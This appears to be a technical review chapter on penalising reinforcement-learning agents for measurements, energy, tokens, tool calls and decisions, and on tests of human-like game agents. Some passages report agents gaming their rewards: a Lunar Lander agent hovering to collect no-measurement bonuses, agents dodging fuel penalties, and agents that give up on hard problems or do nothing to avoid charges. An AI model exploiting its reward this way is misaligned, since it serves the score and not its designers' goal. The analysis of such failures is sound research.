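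TempoRL works similarly but learns from every step while an action is held, whereas DMSOA receives no observations or task rewards until the hold ends. DMSOA therefore uses fewer observations during training as well as afterwards.

The researchers gave the agent extra reward for skipping measurements. In CartPole, a step with a measurement earns 1 point while the pole stays up, and a step without one earns 1.1. They compared DMSOA with an earlier algorithm, OSMBOA, which chooses a new action at every step and decides each time whether to measure. When OSMBOA doesn't measure, it acts on the last measurement.

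| Task | Steps with a measurement, DMSOA | Steps with a measurement, OSMBOA |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 44% | 73% |
| Lunar Lander | 39% | 75% |
| Acrobot | 69% | 49% |

DMSOA made 56% fewer measurements in CartPole and 61% fewer in Lunar Lander than an agent that measures at every step. It also kept the pole up longer than OSMBOA and landed the spacecraft successfully more often. Its best CartPole policy held each action for three steps and made about 70 decisions in 200 steps.

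Acrobot, in which the agent swings a jointed arm above a certain height, was an exception. DMSOA measured more often than OSMBOA but reached the height sooner. Bellinger and colleagues suggest that the arm's movement is harder to predict. OSMBOA took fewer measurements partly because it stopped measuring near the end of an attempt, which sometimes made it take much longer than necessary.

In the Atari game Pong, both agents looked less often when the ball was moving away from their paddle and more often when it was close to either paddle. This was sensible, because they skipped looks that were least likely to change what they should do. But OSMBOA again stopped looking once it expected to win a point, and generally lost the point when that expectation was wrong.

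Rewarding an agent for not measuring can also encourage the wrong behavior. In Lunar Lander, OSMBOA got a slightly higher total reward than DMSOA even though it landed successfully less often. Bellinger and colleagues explain that OSMBOA took longer to land. Each extra step without a measurement added 0.1 points, so the agent could gain by staying in the air. Subtracting a penalty for each measurement instead would avoid this, because a longer flight would then earn no extra reward.

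A further problem with this design is that an agent can avoid penalties by not measuring. Bellinger and colleagues argue that an agent can't know its task reward without a measurement, so it receives only the bonus for an unmeasured step. In Lunar Lander, the task reward includes a small penalty for firing the engines. An agent that doesn't measure avoids this penalty, although a real spacecraft would still burn the fuel.

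### Language models with a bounded context

Language-model agents can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that searches the web usually adds every result to its context, the text that the model reads before producing its next output. The context grows with each search, which makes the agent slower and more expensive to run, and much of the text soon becomes irrelevant.

In 2025, Zijian Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train MEM1, an agent whose context stays nearly constant in size. At each step, the agent writes a short summary that combines what it already knew with what it has just found. The program then deletes the older text, so the agent can use an earlier result only if the summary includes it.

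The agent received a reward for correct answers and no separate penalty for using memory. Summaries that left out an important fact tended to lead to wrong answers, so the agent learned what to keep. Freeman's agents similarly learned to predict because the limit on their observations made prediction useful.

Zhou and colleagues trained MEM1, a model with 7 billion parameters, on tasks that combined two questions and tested it on tasks that combined up to 16. On the longest tasks, it scored 3.5 times as high as a standard model with 14 billion parameters and used 3.7 times less memory. This shows that an agent can handle long tasks without keeping everything it has read. The comparison can't show whether the smaller context improved the answers, because the larger model hadn't trained on these tasks. If the agent deletes a fact that it later needs, it can often recover it with another search.

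## Charging for actions in the reward

MEM1 had to work within a small memory, but its designers didn't deduct anything from its reward for using that memory. Designers often do deduct from the reward when they want an agent to save energy, computation or money. They can fix the size of the deduction before training, or set a limit on use and have the training program adjust the deduction until the agent stays within the limit. A robot whose reward is reduced for the energy it uses can learn to walk at low speed and trot at higher speed without anyone programming either gait. But if the deduction is too large, the agent may do best by not acting at all.

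### Fixed and adjustable weights

With a fixed penalty, the agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ J_C(π),

where J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π, J_C(π) is its expected cost, such as the energy it uses, and λ is a weight in points per unit of cost. In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer states a limit d instead of a weight:

max J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

The training program usually still subtracts λ times the cost, but it changes λ as training goes on. After each round k, it measures the cost of the current policy and sets

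λ_(k+1) = max(0, λ_k + α(J_C(π_k) − d)),

where α is a step size. The weight rises while the agent exceeds the limit, falls while the agent is below it, and never drops below zero.

In the StarCraft example from the first section, fast control earned 20 points a second with ten actions, and a planned attack earned 8 points with one. The planned attack became the better choice when the penalty per action exceeded 4/3 points. Suppose the limit is an average of 3 actions a second, λ starts at 0 and α is 0.1. For simplicity, assume the agent finds the best tactic for the current λ before each update.

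| Round | λ | Best tactic | Actions per second | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Fast control | 10 | 0 + 0.1 × (10 − 3) = 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | Fast control | 10 | 0.7 + 0.1 × (10 − 3) = 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | Planned attack | 1 | 1.4 + 0.1 × (1 − 3) = 1.2 |

In the fourth round, λ is below 4/3 again, so the agent returns to fast control. λ keeps moving above and below 4/3, and the agent keeps switching between fast control, which breaks the limit, and the plan, which uses only a third of the allowed actions. The best policy under this limit is the mixture from the first section, which runs fast control in bursts and the plan the rest of the time. The switching is less of a problem when each extra action adds less reward than the one before, because a small change in λ then changes the action rate only slightly.

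Unlike AlphaStar's cap, this kind of limit applies only to the average cost, so the agent can exceed it for much of its training.

### Why a limit is often easier to state

A weight has meaning only relative to the rest of the reward. If a designer doubles the reward for winning, λ has to double as well to have the same effect, but a limit of 3 actions a second works as before. It is also hard to predict how an agent will respond to a particular weight, and several weights can interfere with each other.

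Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly this becomes a problem. They trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They first tried fixed penalties, testing seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

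With only the marker requirement, many weights worked, because looking at a marker hardly interferes with walking. With the lava requirement added, only two of the 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both requirements and navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations worked. A finer search might have found one, but each additional requirement multiplies the number of runs by seven.

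The researchers then stated the requirements as limits. Each requirement has a cost of 1 on any step where the character breaks it and 0 on any other step, so the average cost is the share of time the character spends breaking it. A designer can write "in lava at most 1% of the time" without knowing anything about the reward. The program adjusts a separate λ for each limit.

After some changes to the method, their agent reached the goal while meeting five limits at once. It trained for 10 million steps and each run in the search trained for 3 million, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the search used more than a billion steps in total and still failed with three requirements.

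Limits are less convenient when the cost has no natural scale. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who first had to train an agent without limits to learn what a typical cost was. And when the cost is a real expense, such as electricity, the designer may know the price but have no particular limit in mind.

### Paying for energy

Designers of robots charge for several different things, which are easy to confuse.

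| Charge | What the robot pays for | What it can still do for free |
|---|---|---|
| Energy penalty | The power its motors use | Change its commands rapidly, if this takes little power |
| Smoothness penalty | The difference between one command and the next | Run its motors steadily at full power |
| Charge or limit on decisions | Each time the policy chooses a new action | Hold an action that uses a lot of energy |

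Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, used an energy penalty to train the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kilograms. At each step it earned

r = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − v_y² − ω² − 0.04P,

where v is its forward speed, v* the target speed, v_y its sideways speed, ω its turning speed and P the power of its 12 motors. The first term is a bonus for staying upright. The researchers couldn't measure the robot's electricity use directly, so they estimated P by multiplying the torque (turning force) of each motor by the speed of its joint and adding the results. This estimate leaves out some of the real consumption. A motor that holds a bent leg in place draws current, but the joint isn't moving, so the formula counts its power as zero.

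They trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, using the same reward weights each time. The table compares the energy each policy used per metre in simulation with that of a conventional controller, for which an engineer had chosen the order of footfalls.

| Target speed | Gait the robot learned | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 m/s | Walk, moving one foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 |
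| 0.9 m/s | Trot, with diagonal pairs of feet landing together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, with all four feet landing at about the same time | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The reward doesn't describe any gait, but the robot learned different ones because the gait that uses the least energy depends on speed. When Fu and colleagues ran the conventional controller with each gait at a range of speeds, trotting was efficient only around 0.9 metres a second. Walking used less energy at lower speeds, and bouncing used less at higher ones. Biologists explain why horses change gait in the same way. The learned gaits also worked on the real robot without further training. The conventional controller wasn't designed to save energy, so the large savings at the two lower speeds are less surprising.

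Without the energy penalty, the robot learned to tap its feet on the ground very rapidly, a movement that could burn out real motors. The penalty changed this strategy, but it wasn't enough by itself to produce a natural gait. When the researchers kept the penalty and trained the robot on perfectly flat ground, all ten runs produced tilted, unstable gaits. They got natural gaits only when they made the ground slightly uneven, which forced the robot to lift its feet.

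Training one policy for all speeds also failed at first. The robot learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speed even though this wasted energy. Bouncing would have earned more reward, but the robot didn't learn it. Fu and colleagues solved this by having the new policy imitate the three separate policies early in training.

### Paying for changes of command

Policies for robots and drones often switch their motors up and down many times a second, which wastes power and wears out the hardware. A smoothness penalty lowers the reward according to how much each command differs from the previous one. Robotics papers often call this an "action rate" penalty, although it doesn't limit how many actions the robot takes.

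Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, applied the penalty to the policy network directly instead of subtracting it from the reward. If J(π) is what the algorithm would normally maximise, their method, CAPS, maximises

J(π) − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_(t+1))‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄)‖,

where s_t and s_(t+1) are successive states and s̄ is a slightly altered copy of s_t. The first penalty keeps each command close to the next one. The second makes the policy give similar commands in similar states, so that small measurement errors don't shake the motors.

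When the reward includes a penalty for actions, the agent has to learn from experience which commands lower its score, and its estimates may be poor. The training program can calculate the CAPS penalties exactly from the policy's outputs, so it can also compute how to change the network to reduce them.

The researchers tested the method on a four-rotor drone that had to turn at the speed its pilot requested. They compared it with a conventional controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with a complicated reward designed to encourage smooth flight.

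| Controller | Tracking error in flight, degrees per second | Current, amps |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Neuroflight | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| Successive commands penalty only | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Similar states penalty only | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.3 | 4.9 |

CAPS drew 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was nearly twice as large. The conventional controller followed the pilot about as well as Neuroflight while drawing only 8.1 amps, so roughly 15 of Neuroflight's 23 amps seem to have been wasted. CAPS drew about 3 amps less than the conventional controller, and this further saving may have come from responding less to the pilot. Mysore and colleagues consider the larger error acceptable for real flight.

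The CAPS agents also had a simpler reward than Neuroflight's, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the CAPS penalties. In CAPS's favour, its figures are averages over ten trained agents, all of which could fly, while the Neuroflight figures come from the best agent its developers had. Most of their other agents weren't safe to fly.

A filter can smooth a trained policy's commands without changing the policy, but it can also make control worse. Mysore and colleagues tested this on a simple tracking task. Some filters made the policy overshoot, and one made it lose control completely. The policy had learned how the system responds to its commands, and the filter changed that response.

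### Paying for decisions

In *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025), policies choose an action and how long to hold it, and lose c points per decision. The paper compares a fixed c with an adjustable one. For the adjustable version, the designer chooses a budget K, the share of steps on which the policy may make a new decision, and the program adjusts c with the update rule above.

They tested the fixed charge on a small racing car and on the Go1, a four-legged robot that normally makes 50 decisions a second. On the Go1, a charge of 0.001 points or less had no effect on how often it made decisions. A charge of 0.005 points cut the number of decisions by more than half with no loss of task reward, but at 0.05 points task reward collapsed, so the useful range was narrow. On the car, which had to turn around and park, the size of the charge hardly mattered because the policy made few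 decisions anyway.

The charges were 0.005 for the Go1, 0.1 for the car and 20 for a simulated robot arm. These values mostly reflect the scale of each task's reward, and a designer couldn't have guessed one from another. A budget of 40%, by contrast, would mean the same thing for all three machines. With the adjustable charge, the Go1 deviated from its budget by less than 5% on average. It matched the task reward of the 50-decision policy at budgets of 60% and 70%, but fell short at 30% and 40%.

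Sukhija and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the tight budget, but that can't be the only cause, because the policy with a fixed charge of 0.005 also made decisions on about 40% of steps and had no shortfall. Training with a constantly changing charge may have made learning harder, although differences between the tests could also be responsible.

On the real Go1, the policy with the fixed charge made 64% fewer decisions than the ordinary one and earned slightly more task reward. It made about 17 decisions a second while standing still, rising to 50 when someone pushed it. To test whether this timing mattered, the researchers also trained a policy that always made 20 decisions a second, the adaptive policy's average. The two policies earned similar average rewards in simulation, but the fixed-rate policy's results varied much more between training runs, from 21.5 to 31.7, compared with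 29.7 to 30.6 for the adaptive policy.

The experiments were too short to measure energy use, but the car's throttle commands changed 21% less in total, which should reduce wear. Long holds are less safe, though, because with a ten-step hold, the longest the researchers tried on the Go1, the robot could take a fifth of a second to respond to a push.

### Paying for tokens

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and much of it is unnecessary. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared two versions of the same small model on competition mathematics. The reasoning version wrote five to eight times as many tokens as the ordinary version even when both got the right answer.

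Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small reasoning model to control its length. They added an instruction to each problem to think for a certain number of tokens, chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. If n is the length of the model's output and n* the target, the first version of the reward is

r = C − α|n* − n|,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. This is a length target, so the model also loses reward for being too brief. A second version sets a maximum:

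r = C × clip(α(n* − n) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where "clip" means that the program raises any value below 0 to 0 and lowers any value above 1 to 1. The table shows both rewards for a target of 1,000 tokens, with the same α.

| Answer | Tokens | Exact target | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Correct | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Correct | 3,000 | 0.40 | 0 |
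| Wrong | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 3,000 | −0.60 | 0 |

A model that has solved the problem in 500 tokens gets more reward for writing another 500 if the target length is exact, but more for stopping if the target is a maximum.

On mathematics problems, the exact version came within about 3% of the requested length on average. Its accuracy was about 1% lower than that of the same model trained without a length target, and most of the loss was on AIME, a difficult American competition. The maximum version matched the model without a target, and sometimed used half as many tokens as the exact version. Aggarwal and Welleck had trained the model without a target on at most 4,000 tokens, because longer training was too expensive. They expect their method would need longer training to match the original model, which had trained with up to 24,000. The result is therefore weak evidence about how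 brevity affects accuracy on problems that need very long reasoning.

The limit also changed how the model reasoned. When it had about 4,000 tokens, it used words associated with checking and correcting itself roughly twice as often, in proportion to length, as when it had about 500. So its short answers contained a smaller share of checking than its long ones.

An earlier method, S1, cuts a model off when it runs out of tokens, often in the middle of its reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck trained their model under the limit, and with 512 or 1,024 tokens it was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than S1. It had learned to finish in time, much as AlphaStar learned to ration its actions.

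Shorter reasoning can accompany higher accuracy. *TACLer* (2026) reports that a model trained with a curriculum suited to it produced reasoning 42.7% shorter than the original model's, with accuracy 11.2% higher. The accuracy gain reflects the training as a whole, so it isn't evidence that shorter reasoning by itself improves answers.

### Paying for tool calls

Some language-model agents can call tools to search the web or run code. Each call takes time and often costs money, and agents tend to make calls they don't need. *OTC* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward that depends on both the correctness of the answer and the number of calls.

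A simple reward of this kind gives a wrong answer 0 points and a correct answer n/m points, where m is the number of calls the agent made and n is the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same problem. If the only correct attempts use two and four calls, they earn 1 and 0.5 points. OTC uses a different formula but, according to *CARE-PO* (2026), also compares each attempt with the fewest calls among the correct ones. The standard therefore changes as the agent changes. If every correct attempt uses four calls, each earns 1 point, even if two calls would have been enough.

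Wang and colleagues report up to 73.1% fewer tool calls with comparable accuracy, and an increase in tool productivity of up to 229.4%. The conference version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, defines tool productivity as the number of correct answers divided by the total number of calls. This measure is risky to use alone because it can rise while accuracy falls. An agent that answers 80 questions correctly with 200 calls has a productivity of 0.4. If it cuts back to 60 calls and gets only 60 of the same questions right, its productivity rises by 150%, to 1.

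*AdaTIR* (2026) is less favourable to OTC, reporting a 14.2% drop in OTC's accuracy in one comparison. AdaTIR's own method adjusts the charge to the difficulty of the problem. On AIME 2024 problems, it raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points over the baseline with 44.4% fewer calls. The comparison with OTC isn't quite fair, because the AdaTIR agent could make only one call per problem, which automatically keeps its number of calls low, while the OTC agent could make up to three.

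| Method | Accuracy | Tokens or calls |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Welleck, exact target | About 1% lower than without a target | Within about 3% of the requested length |
| Aggarwal and Welleck, maximum | Same as without a target | Up to half as many tokens as with the exact target |
| *TACLer* | 11.2% higher than the original model | 42.7% shorter reasoning |
| Wang and colleagues | Comparable, by their own account | Up to 73.1% fewer calls |
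| *AdaTIR* | 6.6 points higher on AIME 2024 | 44.4% fewer calls |

These studies used different models and problems, so the table can't show which method is best.

Fewer tool calls aren't always better. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), a model learned to solve arithmetic puzzles with a tool. Reinforcement learning increased its calls from fewer than one per attempt to about one, and its accuracy rose at the same time. Penalizing each call in the reward could have prevented this improvement.

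Charging for one resource can also make an agent use more of another. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) found that agents which reasoned at length before acting made fewer tool calls, and more than 70% of those calls succeeded. Agents that reasoned briefly made many more calls, which failed more often. A designer who charges only for calls may therefore get an agent that uses more tokens, and one who charges only for tokens may get an agent that makes careless calls. To reduce the total cost, the designer has to charge for both, roughly in line with what each actually costs.

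### When doing nothing pays best

If an action succeeds with probability p, adds b points to the reward when it succeeds and subtracts c points either way, it is worth taking only when pb is greater than c. At the start of training, p is usually low.

Suppose a model can answer a question only by searching. A correct answer earns 1 point, and each search subtracts 0.2. Before training, the model writes poor queries and finds the answer 10% of the time, so searching earns −0.1 points on average, while not searching earns 0. With practice, it could find the answer 70% of the time and earn 0.5 points on average, but the penalty trains it to stop searching before it gets that practice. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can lead models to avoid tools in this way.

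Fu's walking robot went through a similar stage. Early in training it learned to stand still, which uses very little energy, and only later began to walk. The reward formula explains why it didn't keep standing still. Standing still gives a reward of 20v* − 20v*, or zero. Walking at exactly 0.9 metres a second gives 18 points a step minus the energy penalty, which is more than standing still gives as long as the motors use less than 450 watts.

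The bonus for staying upright matters because every other term in the formula is normally a penalty. Without the bonus, even a robot that walked perfectly would lose points at every step. Since an attempt ends when the robot falls, it would score highest by falling immediately. Roy and colleagues warn more generally that penalties can make an agent end the task as soon as possible, and that bonuses can make it delay the end, as the agent that hovered in Lunar Lander did.

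Adjustable weights don't prevent inaction. When Roy and colleagues first imposed all five limits on their game character, it learned to obey all of them but never reached the goal. Any attempt to reach it would have broken some limits at first. Their method also made the weights of the limits and the main reward add up to 1, so the main reward had almost no weight while the character was still breaking limits.

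They had introduced this rule to solve another problem, unstable training when a limit can't be met. In one test they gave the character an impossible limit, never touching the ground, and replaced it with a reasonable one after 7.5 million steps. Under the ordinary update rule, λ grew without bound while the limit was impossible, and the character's performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when the weights added up to 1.

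To get the character moving, the researchers added another limit, which required it to reach the goal in 99% of attempts. This limit had its own weight, which rose when the character failed to reach the goal, and the character learned to do the task while respecting the other limits. It learned much faster when the program also applied this weight to the main reward, which gave the character credit for getting closer to the goal.

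A simpler remedy is to start with a small charge and raise it once the agent has learned the task, as Lu and colleagues did with their charge for information. An adjustable weight that starts at zero has a similar effect if it doesn't rise faster than the agent can learn.

### Stopping too early on hard problems

Charging for actions can make an agent give up on hard problems while it stays active on easy ones. Suppose a model can think for 1,000 or 3,000 tokens and loses 0.2 points for every 1,000 tokens it uses. Thinking for 3,000 tokens instead of 1,000 raises its accuracy from 90% to 92% on an easy problem and from 10% to 40% on a hard one.

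| Problem | Tokens | Accuracy | Average reward, charge on every attempt | Average reward, charge on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Easy | 3,000 | 92% | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 10% | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Hard | 3,000 | 40% | −0.20 | 0.16 |

If the reward penalizes thinking on every attempt, the model should think briefly about the easy problem and guess blindly on the hard one, because a guess incurs no penalty and would score better there than either option. If the penalty applies only when the answer is correct, the model should still think briefly about the easy problem but use all 3,000 tokens on the hard one. The average penalty is then proportional to the chance of success, so it is lower on hard problems.

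Aggarwal and Welleck's maximum version penalizes length only when the answer is correct. On AIME, it lost no accuracy, while their exact version lost some. This fits the example, but the exact version also had to use the same number of tokens on every problem, so the comparison doesn't show which difference affected accuracy.

If the reward penalizes length only when the answer is correct, a model can write long incorrect answers without penalty, and the designer still pays for the computation. A hard limit on length can contain this expense. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, ThinkPrune, which continues a model's training under a token limit.

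Some charges also leave the model with nothing to learn from. Many of these systems use GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt the same problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each tool call subtracts 0.2, a correct answer with five calls scores 0, the same as a wrong answer with none. *CARE-PO* notes that when a charge makes all the scores in a group equal, GRPO gets no signal for how to change the model. This is most likely on hard problems, where the few correct attempts tend to incur large charges. Aggarwal and Welleck reduced the risk by lowering the reward gradually above the maximum length instead of cutting it to zero, though a correct answer that is more than about 1,700 tokens too long still earns nothing.

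AdaTIR deals with the problem more directly by making the charge depend on a task's difficulty, but the program then needs a way to judge difficulty. If it uses the model's own success rate, a task can look hard just because the model hasn't yet learned to solve it. The charge would then start low and rise as the model improved, which is probably what a designer would want.

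## Whether limited agents behave like people

The penalties in the previous section mostly save resources, such as electricity or tokens. Designers also limit agents to make them seem human, which is harder to check because "human-like" can refer to an agent's speed, movements or strategy. An agent can be human-like in one of these senses but not another. For example, AlphaStar was as fast as the best professional players, but one of them thought its strategies were entirely its own.

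| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is no faster than a person | Action rates and reaction times of people and agents in the same situations, such as combat | An average over a whole game |
| Its movements look human | Judges who can't pick out the person in paired recordings, or movements that differ from people's no more than people's differ from each other | A low count of one odd habit |
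| Its strategy is one a person would choose | The agent's choices over whole games, compared with those of people in the same positions | A short clip or a high win rate |

Most of the experiments below test movement, often with clips of less than half a minute. They offer only hints about strategy.

### Limits modelled on the body

In *Evaluating Human-like Behaviors of Video-Game Agents Autonomously Acquired with Biological Constraints*, Fujii, Sato and colleagues (2013) tried to produce play that looked human without using recordings of people. They trained agents on Infinite Mario Bros., an imitation of Nintendo's running and jumping games, and imposed what they called biological constraints. They added random noise to the agents' observations, delayed them by a few frames and, to imitate tiredness, subtracted reward for operating the keys. They also made the agents balance repetition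 against novelty.

*Autonomous Generation of Human-like Behaviors of Video-Game Agents using Biological Constraints* (Katayose, 2016), the project's final report, concludes that people found the agents' behaviour more human than that of real players. This is encouraging, but it is also a reason to be cautious about ratings, because raters who score an agent above real people must have an idea of human play that real people don't always fit. An agent that hesitates before every hole, for example, may fit that idea better than a skilled player does.

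Such limits are likely to change an agent's strategy. An agent with perfect vision can jump exactly at the edge of a hole, with no safety margin. If the agent instead sees its distance from the hole with a typical error of 5 pixels (one standard deviation), aiming for the edge makes it jump too late about half the time. Aiming 10 pixels earlier reduces that to about 2%.

Morita and Hosobe (2023), in *Video Game Agents with Human-like Behavior using the Deep Q-Network*, saw this kind of change when they applied noise, delay and tiredness to both Q-learning and a deep Q-network. Fujii's team had used Q-learning, the simpler method. A deep Q-network estimates action values with a neural network and plays much better. The limited agents jumped with a little room to spare and waited for a chance to advance when there were many enemies, whereas agents without limits dodged danger at the last moment.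 These were the researchers' own impressions, but they concern strategy as well as movement.

The deep Q-network still looked mechanical, particularly when it easily defeated enemies that surrounded it. Morita and Hosobe therefore added a limit they called confusion, which increased the noise and raised the delay from four frames to six when many enemies or other objects surrounded Mario. They showed seven clips of about 20 seconds to ten people aged 19 to 23, all of whom had played Mario games for more than ten hours. The participants rated each player from 1 to 7, first for human-likeness and then for skill.

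| Player | Human-likeness | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no limits | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Q-learning with noise, delay and tiredness | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Q-learning with confusion as well | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Deep Q-network, no limits | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| Deep Q-network with noise, delay and tiredness | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Deep Q-network with confusion as well | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Person | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The limits made both agents look more human, but also made them play worse. Weaker play can't be the whole reason raters found them more human. Without limits, the Q-learning agent had nearly the same skill rating as the person but a human-likeness rating of only 2.3. Confusion lowered that agent's skill without making it look more human.

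Small differences in the table mean little because the study used only ten raters and one clip per player. The deep Q-network's rise from 1.7 to 4.3 is more convincing, although the clip of the person still scored 1.1 points higher than the best agent. One comment suggests that the agent lacked pauses, since the person sometimes seemed to stop and think about the next move while the agent kept going. None of the four limits would produce such pauses, because the agent needs no extra time to make a hard decision.

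### Penalising what looks unnatural

Adding noise and delay to an agent imitates some of the causes of human behaviour. A designer can instead penalise behaviour that doesn't look human. In three-dimensional games, for example, agents often shake from side to side or spin on the spot to look around, which people seldom do.

A fixed penalty is hard to set because an agent may need some of this movement to play well. Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Human-Like RL*, deal with this by reversing the usual constrained Markov decision process. Instead of maximising the score while keeping a cost below a limit, they minimise the cost while keeping the score above a threshold:

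min J_C(π), subject to J_R(π) ≥ V_min.

Ho and colleagues suggest setting V_min at 80% of the best score an agent reaches without the costs. The designer has to train an unrestricted agent first, but doesn't need to know how much shaking the task requires.

The shaking cost is the number of changes of direction in the last eight actions, divided by seven. An agent that presses left, nothing, right, right, left, nothing, nothing, right changes direction three times, so its shaking cost is 3/7. A full turn in either direction adds 1 to the spinning cost.

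The training program subtracts these costs from the reward with a weight that depends on how well the agent is doing:

Λ = W / (1 + e^(−(V_avg − V_min)/h)).

Here V_avg is the average score over the last ten games, W is the largest possible weight and h sets how gradually the weight changes. With W = 1, V_min = 80 and h = 5, an agent that averages 60 points has a weight of only 0.02, so it can learn the game with almost no penalty. The weight is 0.5 at 80 points and 0.88 at 90. Keeping the weight low at first avoids the problem from the previous section, in which an early penalty teaches an agent to do nothing.

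Ho and colleagues tested the method on Banana Collector, in which agents gather yellow bananas and avoid blue ones. Agents with the adaptive weight scored slightly below an ordinary agent, but they shook much less and hardly spun. A second version, which calculates the weight from a Lagrange multiplier (λ in the previous section), shook about as much as the eight people who played the game. All of the agents outscored the people. An agent with a constant weight of 1 scored lowest of the four agents. It hardly shook but spun about as much as the ordinary agent.

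In three of four further games, the adaptive weight also removed nearly all shaking and spinning with little or no loss of score. The exception was a maze with a hidden platform, where the agent had to look around to find its goal. When the agent started to do well, the weight rose and discouraged it from looking around. Its score then fell, and its performance fluctuated throughout training.

These results show that a designer can remove particular habits with little loss of score. They are weaker evidence that the agents look human, because the measure counts the same two habits that the training penalised. The method also pushes both counts as low as the score allows, while people do shake a little, so a designer who wants human movement would do better to aim for the human level than for zero.

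### The Navigation Turing Test

Researchers can test whether an agent looks human by asking people. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) showed pairs of videos to 60 coworkers recruited through internal mailing lists. In each video, a character in a modern combat game ran across a map to one of 16 possible destinations, without fighting or jumping. Raters chose the video more likely to show a human player, explained their choice and said how certain they were.

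The researchers tested two navigation agents trained with reinforcement learning. The symbolic agent received a few numbers, such as the direction and distance of the goal. The hybrid agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Raters correctly told the person from the symbolic agent 77% of the time and from the hybrid agent 84% of the time.

However, when raters compared the two agents directly, most thought the hybrid looked more human. The preference was 78% in one group and 62% in the other, although the researchers had matched the videos. Devlin and colleagues suggest that what raters had already seen may have influenced them. Ratings may therefore depend on the comparison as well as the agent.

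In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) set out to build an agent that could pass this test without learning from human recordings. They watched the hybrid and symbolic agents and noted three faults: sudden turns, frequent collisions with walls and occasional slow movement. They then added a penalty for each fault to the hybrid agent's reward. For example, the agent lost 0.05 points for hitting a wall and earned 1 point for reaching the goal.

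The researchers also let the new agent choose among six turning angles in each direction, starting at 18 degrees. The earlier agents could turn only by 30, 45 or 90 degrees, so even a small correction looked abrupt, which probably made them look less human. Because the researchers introduced the penalties and the finer turns together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

The judges were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each watched six pairs of videos and said which character in each pair moved more like a person would in the real world.

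| Agent | Judges | Median share of correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 67–100% |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 83–100% |
| With penalties and finer turns | 92 | 50% | 50–50% |

The researchers counted an agent as passing if the confidence interval for the judges' accuracy included 50%, the result of guessing. Only the new agent passed. All three agents needed about 12 seconds to reach the goal, so skill at the task doesn't explain the difference. The judges were about as confident with the new agent as with the symbolic one, though they were right much less often about the new agent.

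This is the best evidence here that an agent can look human without human recordings, but it covers a narrow case. All the judges of a given agent saw the same six pairs of videos, so adding judges makes the result more precise for those videos but doesn't show whether it would hold for others. A score of three out of six also doesn't prove that judges were guessing. Every judge would get that score if the agent was easy to identify in three pairs and the person looked robotic in the other three.

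### What the judges noticed

Milani and colleagues also analysed 395 of the judges' explanations from the tests of the hybrid agent and the new one. Two researchers sorted the explanations into six kinds of reason.

| Reason | Example of what judges considered |
|---|---|
| Smooth movement | Steady or jerky turns of the body or camera |
| Sense of purpose | Whether the character seemed to know where to go |
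| Avoiding collisions | Running into boxes and walls |
| Response to surroundings | Staying on paths, exploring or collecting useful items |
| Intuition | A feeling that the movement was natural |
| Comparison with themselves | Whether the judge would play that way |

Judges mentioned the same broad qualities when describing both human and non-human movement. One judge thought one character was human because it ran in straight lines towards its goal, and the other wasn't because it ran in circles and into objects. The penalties for sudden turns and collisions target two of these qualities.

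Only a few of the reasons concern strategy, such as whether a character ignores health items on its way. The task has one destination and no opponent, so a player has little to decide. An agent that passes this test might still fight, explore or cooperate in ways no person would.

### Automatic scores

Human judges are too slow to rate every version of an agent during training, so Devlin's team also tried to automate the test. They trained six kinds of neural network to tell recordings of people from recordings of agents. Some received the character's positions, some video, and others a compressed image of the whole run.

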